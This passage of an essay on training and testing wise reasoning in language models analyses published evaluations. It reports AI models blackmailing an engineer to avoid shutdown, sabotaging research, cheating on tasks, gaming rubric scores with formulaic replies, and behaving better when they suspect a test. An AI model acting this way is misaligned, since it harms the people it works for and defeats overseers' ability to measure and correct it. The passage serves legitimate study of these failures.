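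2*q*(1 − *q*).

If *q* is two-thirds, this comes to 44 per cent. Both invented models therefore give consistent answers no more often than a model that favours the writer two-thirds of the time regardless of the case.

Perfectly compatible verdicts wouldn't prove wisdom either. A model that always blamed the husband would never contradict itself, and neither would one that never reached a verdict. People who have read both letters would need to judge whether each verdict was reasonable, and the results should include how often the model declined to give one.

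Earlier studies suggest three precautions. People should check that both letters contain every important fact, since GPT-4o lost important details in about half of its retellings. The model should answer in free text, because the words "yes" and "no" can influence the choice. If the results are meant to describe what the public sees, researchers should test the chat website as well as the API.

Real letters also differ because each party usually leaves out something that only the other would mention. Different verdicts may then be reasonable, because the model has received different evidence. A second version of the test could omit one important fact from each letter. The wife's letter might leave out her husband's five o'clock start, and his might leave out a promise he made before the wedding. Each answer would show useful humility if it included a caveat about the kind of fact that could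 change the verdict, such as "if he has to be up before dawn, I'd see this differently".

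## Does training for wise reasoning carry over to new situations?

Nobody seems to have trained a language model on a wise-reasoning rubric and then checked how it behaves in situations unlike those in its training. The closest evidence concerns ethical conduct. When Anthropic trained Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas, Claude almost stopped misbehaving in a very different test. Training on cases like those in the test needed far more data to get the same result and didn't improve Claude's results on separate audits. Wise reasoning might carry over in the same way, but that is only a guess. If models can tell when researchers are testing them, it will also be hard to check.

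### When the rubric becomes the target

Psychologists designed their rubrics to measure how people already reason, but developers could also use a rubric to train a model through reinforcement learning. In each of many rounds, the model writes several answers to a letter, a judge scores each one, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Training may not teach a model wise reasoning. The model could easily learn to write the formulaic reply to the newlywed. That reply suits almost any letter and could earn full marks.

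As an invented example, suppose that before training, 20 of a model's 100 answers score at least 12, and 15 of those deal with the particular quarrel while 5 are formulaic. After training, 90 answers score at least 12, but only 30 of them deal with the quarrel. The training has done some good by doubling the number of high-scoring answers that deal with the quarrel, but the chance that a high-scoring answer does so has fallen from 75 per cent (15 of 20) to 33 per cent (30 of 90). This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

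Training also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rewards the phrase "every marriage is different", the model learns to write it more often. Piran's rubric would be harder to exploit because it gives little credit to considerations that don't affect the decision, but a judge can also be wrong about whether they do.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes something close to training against a score. AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. But Anthropic warns that such tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

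### Training the choice of strategy

Johnson and colleagues expect that a model scored only on its outputs during training will often copy a wise person's decisions without being metacognitively wise. The difference would matter most in unfamiliar cases. A model that has learned to recommend compromise in marital arguments may recommend it to a woman whose husband locks her in, because it never learned to check whether compromise was appropriate.

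They propose two ways around the problem. One is to train the model in two steps. It first learns to choose the right strategy, such as recognising when to be intellectually humble, and then learns to carry it out. The first step requires both cases that call for humility and cases where it is out of place. Suppose half the training letters omit an important fact and the other half include everything the adviser needs. A model that always writes "I may be missing something" would choose correctly only half the time, but a coder using Grossmann's rubric might give it credit for every letter.

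The other proposal is to have the model state its strategy and its answer, and to reward it only when both are right. The table applies this to the letter about the locked door, assuming the right strategy is to put the wife's safety first.

| Strategy the model states | Advice it gives | Reward based on advice alone | Reward based on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put her safety first | Get help | Yes | Yes |
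| Look for a compromise | Get help | Yes | No |
| Put her safety first | Ask him to unlock the door on alternate nights | No | No |
| Look for a compromise | Ask him to unlock the door on alternate nights | No | No |

The two rewards differ only in the second row, where the model gives good advice that doesn't follow from its stated strategy. Withholding the reward there discourages lucky guesses and copied verdicts. But the model also generates the stated strategy, and models often give explanations that omit what influenced their answers, so a model could learn to attach the right label to advice it reached in some other way. Someone must also decide in advance which strategy is right, which is easy for the locked door but much harder for an ordinary quarrel about bedtime.

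Johnson and colleagues also consider whether no amount of training would be enough, just as no amount of exposure to language will get a squirrel to talk. They suspect that people learn rules of thumb from experience but owe their metacognitive abilities mainly to evolution. Language models have no feedback from later layers of the network to earlier ones, which may limit how well they can reflect on their own thinking.

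One remedy they suggest is a built-in checkpoint that makes a model reconsider when its confidence falls below a threshold. That could help with problems that are difficult for the model, but it wouldn't have helped GPT-4 with the bedtime letter if GPT-4 was already confident that the husband was controlling.

### Practising on other people's dilemmas

The best evidence that training can carry over comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Earlier tests put AI models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal, or avoid a shutdown, by doing something unethical. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer by threatening to reveal his affair. The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

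They then trained copies of the model to imitate different sets of example answers. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| What the examples showed | Size | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in situations like the tests | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with more discussion of the AI's ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
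| More examples of that kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

(The paper's introduction gives the last figure as zero.) Training on the advice examples matched the result of the largest set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The advice examples also looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, whereas in the test Claude itself had to decide what to do.

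The model trained on advice also did best overall in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Training on test-like examples reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in this assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like situations before release, shows the same problem. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The two models differed in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

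This result is encouraging for wise reasoning because the advice examples resemble the letters that Grossmann's coders score. In each example, someone describes a difficult situation and the model writes a thoughtful reply. The study shows that training a model to write such replies can change how it acts.

The quality of the replies was crucial, though. Claude drafted each one, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training. The team also tried selecting test-like examples by their scores from a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. This reduced misbehaviour even less than the selection that brought it down to 15 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model judged behaviour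 poorly in these situations. A wise-reasoning judge that gave formulaic replies high scores would cause a similar problem.

Intellectual humility may have contributed to the improvement. To get better test-like examples, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote them. The most effective set told it to openly acknowledge uncertainty about the right course of action. But it also told Claude to be transparent, follow established rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, so we can't tell how much the humility helped.

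In another of their experiments, the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a different name weakens the model's link to the character it learned in training. If so, the "Andrew" prompt, which renames Claude to give it more distance, could also weaken good habits it had learned as Claude. Nobody seems to have tested this with ordinary advice.

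Anthropic's researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, none of which included situations like those in the tests. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller type of model, the benefit of training on constitutional documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

### How far the result reaches

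Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, is much less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in an account of research priorities, so it doesn't refute a particular experiment. It is also compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many kinds of training and singled out the ones that carried over best. Their first attempt, which used test-like examples, generalised poorly.

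The experiments on ethical conduct support some hopes about wise reasoning, but each hope needs a further assumption.

| What the experiments found for ethical conduct | What someone might expect for wise reasoning | Why it might not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Training on advice improved how a model acted in a test | Training on wise advice would help the home agent treat both spouses fairly | Blackmail is plainly wrong, but people may reasonably disagree about when the lamp should go off |
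| Examples that discussed ethical reasons worked better than examples of good behaviour alone | Examples that explain why an adviser should consider both spouses would work better than examples that just do so | The model might learn to repeat the explanation in every answer |
| Improvements survived later reinforcement learning | Wise habits would survive too | The later training rewarded harmlessness, whereas training to please users might encourage the model to take their side |

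A model can also do well in the blackmail test by doing nothing. In an answer that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the trained model considers five options, including blackmail and revealing the affair to the company's leaders, and decides to accept its shutdown. That is good behaviour, but a model with a general preference for inaction, which earlier models showed in moral dilemmas, would make the same decision. Inaction would be harmful in the home-agent case if the husband has told the agent to keep the bedroom door locked, because his wife would stay shut in.

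The broader assessment covers more situations, so inaction is less likely to explain the whole improvement. But it tests for misbehaviour, and an adviser can avoid misbehaving and still offer the newlywed a useless compromise. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that they worked mainly with two sizes of Claude model and can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

### When the model suspects a test

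Even a successful training experiment would leave it unclear how the model behaves when it doesn't think anyone is watching. To observe a decision that the rubric didn't prompt, researchers must avoid mentioning wise reasoning, and the model must not suspect that someone is scoring it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the risk. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalls that the model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests fell to zero, but that it had realised when it was being tested. Anthropic had trained the model on test-like situations, which may have partly taught it to recognise tests, although this is a guess.

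Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, now include measurements of a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of conversations, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

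These figures don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Suppose a model suspects a test in a proportion *s* of trials. It decides well with probability *a* when it suspects one and *b* when it doesn't. The researchers will then find that it decides well in a proportion

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

of trials. If *s* is .4, *a* is .9 and *b* is .6, the result is .72. If the model never suspects a test in ordinary use, it will decide well only .60 of the time there, and running more trials of the same kind won't reveal the difference. cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this effect, which here is the gap between *a* and *b*.

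A small outside experiment suggests that the gap can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat by taking a shortcut. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also measured cheating rather than wise reasoning, and telling a model about a test may affect it differently from letting it suspect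 one on its own.

Researchers can't solve the problem just by discarding answers in which the model mentions a test. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so it might also suspect a test without writing that down. Researchers can also change the model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Lindsey's team did this to counter Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested during a pre-release audit. But researchers are then testing a slightly different model from the one people use.

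A letter about a quarrel may look like a test even if it doesn't mention wise reasoning, especially to a model trained on hundreds of similar letters. A less obvious test would hide the conflict in a routine task. For example, the newlywed might ask the home agent to move her husband's alarm from five to seven so that it won't wake her. She hasn't asked for advice or said that they disagree, and a wise agent would probably check whether he knows about the change. Researchers could stage that request, but the model might also recognize it as a test if the husband's alarm is the only notable detail in the invented household.
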